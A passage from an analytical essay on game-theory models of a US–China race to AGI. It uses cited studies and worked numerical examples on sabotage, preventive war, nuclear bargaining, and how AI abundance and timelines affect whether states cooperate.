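In the first column, the AGI payoffs favor accelerating but today's earnings favor restraint. In the second, the AGI payoffs favor restraint but today's earnings favor accelerating. A larger future makes today's earnings less important, so the AGI payoffs determine the choice in both columns. This is the same result as in the earlier case where the future grows but the present does not, and here it can help or hurt cooperation.

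*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage rather than acceleration. In Root's model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number would not change this dilemma. Root finds that "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse, while risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could make cooperation possible.

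Whether countries would still cooperate in a richer world depends on how the risks of sabotage grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation is worth 4 to a country and sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 5, minus 1.5 for the added risk. Cooperation is then better, by 4 to 3.5. If the economic gains become ten times as large and the deduction for risk stays at 1.5, sabotage is better, by 48.5 to 40. If the deduction also grows tenfold, cooperation is better again, by 40 to 35.

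*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion because its model starts with the race already underway. Suppose the first country to deploy AGI gets 100 and the second gets nothing. Any deployment has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the rival is about to deploy anyway, deploying first is worth 100 − 0.1D and waiting is worth −0.1D, so deploying first is better by 100 whatever D is. With D at 10,000, the country chooses an expected loss of 900 over one of 1,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows with D.

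V cancels out of Powell's condition because it multiplies every term, whereas D cancels out of Tan's because the country faces the same danger whatever it does. The prize still matters in Tan's model, and giving the second country a large enough share of it would stop the countries from racing to deploy too early.

The damage from a preventive war doesn't usually cancel this way, since a state can avoid at least some of it by not attacking. But if a state fears that its rival's AI will cause a catastrophe, waiting exposes it to that danger and attacking might remove the danger, so a larger D is a reason to attack.

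### Nuclear weapons and the size of the loss

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining puzzle, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countries with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and there is no realistic way to test them together. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop an enemy from smuggling small nuclear devices into a country.

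Nuclear weapons make the power shift small, at least for wars of conquest. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon expects that massive growth from AGI would likewise do little to help a country take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons also keep the destroyed fraction close to 1, because a nuclear war that ruined both countries would presumably destroy most of their AI wealth too, however much they had.

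The threat of total loss isn't always enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a state values wealth in proportion to its amount and expects peace to leave it a tenth of the total, V. It would attempt a disarming strike that would win everything if it succeeded and lose everything if it failed, as long as the chance of success were above 10 percent, however large V is. In Fearon's account, the weaker side has less reason to gamble like this because its own nuclear weapons let it resist invasion and blackmail over its vital interests, so it keeps its homeland and independence. Those weapons don't determine how much of the new wealth it would get.

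Fearon doesn't rule out war between nuclear powers. He compares a serious crisis between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. Suppose a state would gain G by winning the crisis, gain nothing by backing down, and lose L in a nuclear war. It would then be willing to accept a risk of nuclear war of up to G/(G + L).

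| Value of winning the crisis (G) | Loss from nuclear war (L) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 10 | 900 | 1% |

If G and L both grow tenfold, the state's bid stays the same. The third row might describe a crisis over control of AI. The prize has grown, but the main loss is still human lives, which leaders value as much as before. The last row fits an old territorial dispute between two countries that AI has made rich. They have much more to lose, but the territory is worth no more than before. Abundance could therefore make some nuclear crises safer and others more dangerous.

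In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts. Even if Fearon is right, a government that thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment.

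Overestimating the power shift, or only the later pies, can make a leader choose war when accurate estimates would favor peace. Overestimating every pie by the same factor doesn't change the choice. Mueller also points out that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expect to copy it and put it to better use. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, B would then be at least as large as A, and there would be no reason to race.

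### How much trust abundance can replace

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that growth from AI might largely end scarcity as a source of conflict, as Drexler hopes, but might also make states afraid that rivals will overtake them. They mention that AI could help countries make binding commitments. That would solve the problem that worries Delaney, who considers shared abundance far better than nuclear war but impossible to promise credibly.

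Delaney doesn't specify how much abundance there would be, which leaves open whether a large enough amount could make up for weak promises. Suppose a declining state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now. The winner would get 90 percent of the total and the loser nothing. If the state waits, its rival may keep a promise to give it half, or may give it nothing.

If the state values wealth in proportion to its amount, it needs to be at least 54 percent confident in the promise, whatever V is. With the utility function x/(x + 1), under which extra wealth eventually stops mattering, the required confidence is 43 percent when V is 1 and 30 percent when V is 1,000. Greater abundance can't lower it below 30 percent, because a promise less likely to come true than a victory is the worse gamble even for a state that would be satisfied with very little.

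*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could gain that trust if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If rivals were already very confident that the United States would get and abuse such an advantage, reassuring them would take major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that rivals would be unsure, in which case a modest increase in their trust might be enough to keep them from attacking.

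### Why sabotage responds differently to scale

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage should deter countries from trying. Sabotage could range from covertly degrading the training of an AI system to physically damaging data centers.

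The proposal assumes that a rival's powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. States that fall behind would keep very little in either case, so they have a strong reason to interfere. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the proposal's supporters regard sabotage, or the threat of it, as much cheaper than racing, and physical attack as a last resort.

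Increasing the value of the future, V, can make a cheap attack with a roughly fixed cost worthwhile, but it doesn't change whether a war that destroys a fixed fraction of V is worthwhile. Suppose a covert operation costs $5 billion, including its diplomatic consequences, and raises the attacker's expected share of the future by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that a war to prevent a power shift of 0.1 would destroy a fifth of V, while fighting at today's odds would gain the declining state 8 percent of V.

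| Value at stake (V) | Gain from sabotage | Cost of sabotage | Gain from war | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $800 billion | $2 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $8 trillion | $20 trillion |

The war is a mistake in every row, but sabotage becomes worthwhile once V exceeds $5 trillion. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would need very little investment, which would make them hard to deter even if they will probably fail.

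The risk of escalation can cancel the gain from sabotage, because even a small chance of war adds an expected loss that grows with V. In the example, a war would leave the declining state worse off by 12 percent of V. If sabotage has a 1 percent chance of starting that war, the expected loss is 0.12 percent of V, which is more than the state gains from sabotage, so sabotage is never worthwhile. If the chance is 0.5 percent, sabotage is worthwhile only when V exceeds $12.5 trillion.

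The more valuable a country's AI projects become, the more it would also lose if a rival it had sabotaged retaliated against them. This deters the leading country more than the trailing one. Mueller and two colleagues have compared the trailing country to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

A government may also be unable to carry out effective sabotage without heavy losses of its own. Mueller expects that attacks small enough to conceal would often have limited effects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attack large enough to be effective would then be close to an ordinary war, and the attacker's losses would no longer be small or fixed. Mazarr also sees no obvious moment at which a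 government should act, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps.

Countries can make sabotage less effective by spreading out and protecting their data centers, as Burdette and Demelash suggest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds its whole strategy around this kind of resilience. In the example, if V grows tenfold and the cost of sabotage stays the same, these measures have to cut the share an attacker can gain to a tenth of what it was just to keep the temptation from growing. Extra security also slows AI development, and Mueller points out that this delay seems more serious the more valuable it is to be first.

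### When the wealth is expected

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thinks economies and armies will then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. By contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, according to the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026).

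Suppose a government gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before and expects AI to multiply income by ten. If the boom starts in two years, the boom years make up 98 percent of total weighted income. If it starts in twenty years, they make up 58 percent. The remainder, about 2 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second, is the income available to keep the peace before the boom.

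Timing has a similar effect in the second model by Abraham and colleagues. With the numbers from the first column of the earlier table, restraint is stable if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below one third. The AI Futures Project's range covers a little over a year, so if a round is a year, nearly all of it is above the limit. If the AGI payoffs and the danger are ten times as large, the limit falls to just under 5 percent a year, and even a forecaster who expects AGI to take decades might put the chance higher than that. In this model, a nearer date and a larger prize both weaken restraint.

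If a shift in power is far off, that may only postpone a war. A government that expects power to shift suddenly in 2046 has no reason to fight now, but it may have one in 2045. If power shifts gradually, the government's odds of winning get worse every year it waits.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will determine when the effects arrive. If they are right, a breakthrough in 2027 would change wealth and power over many years rather than bring a tenfold boom in 2028. During those years, the rising state would have growing income it could use to compensate its rival. Their view weakens the case for preventive war even if AI eventually becomes as valuable as the AI Futures Project expects.

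Governments could also disagree about timing. If the declining state expects the shift in two years and the rising state expects it in twenty, the rising state may see no need for large concessions and offer too little to prevent an attack. Mazarr finds little sign so far of alarm about an imminent shift. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there.
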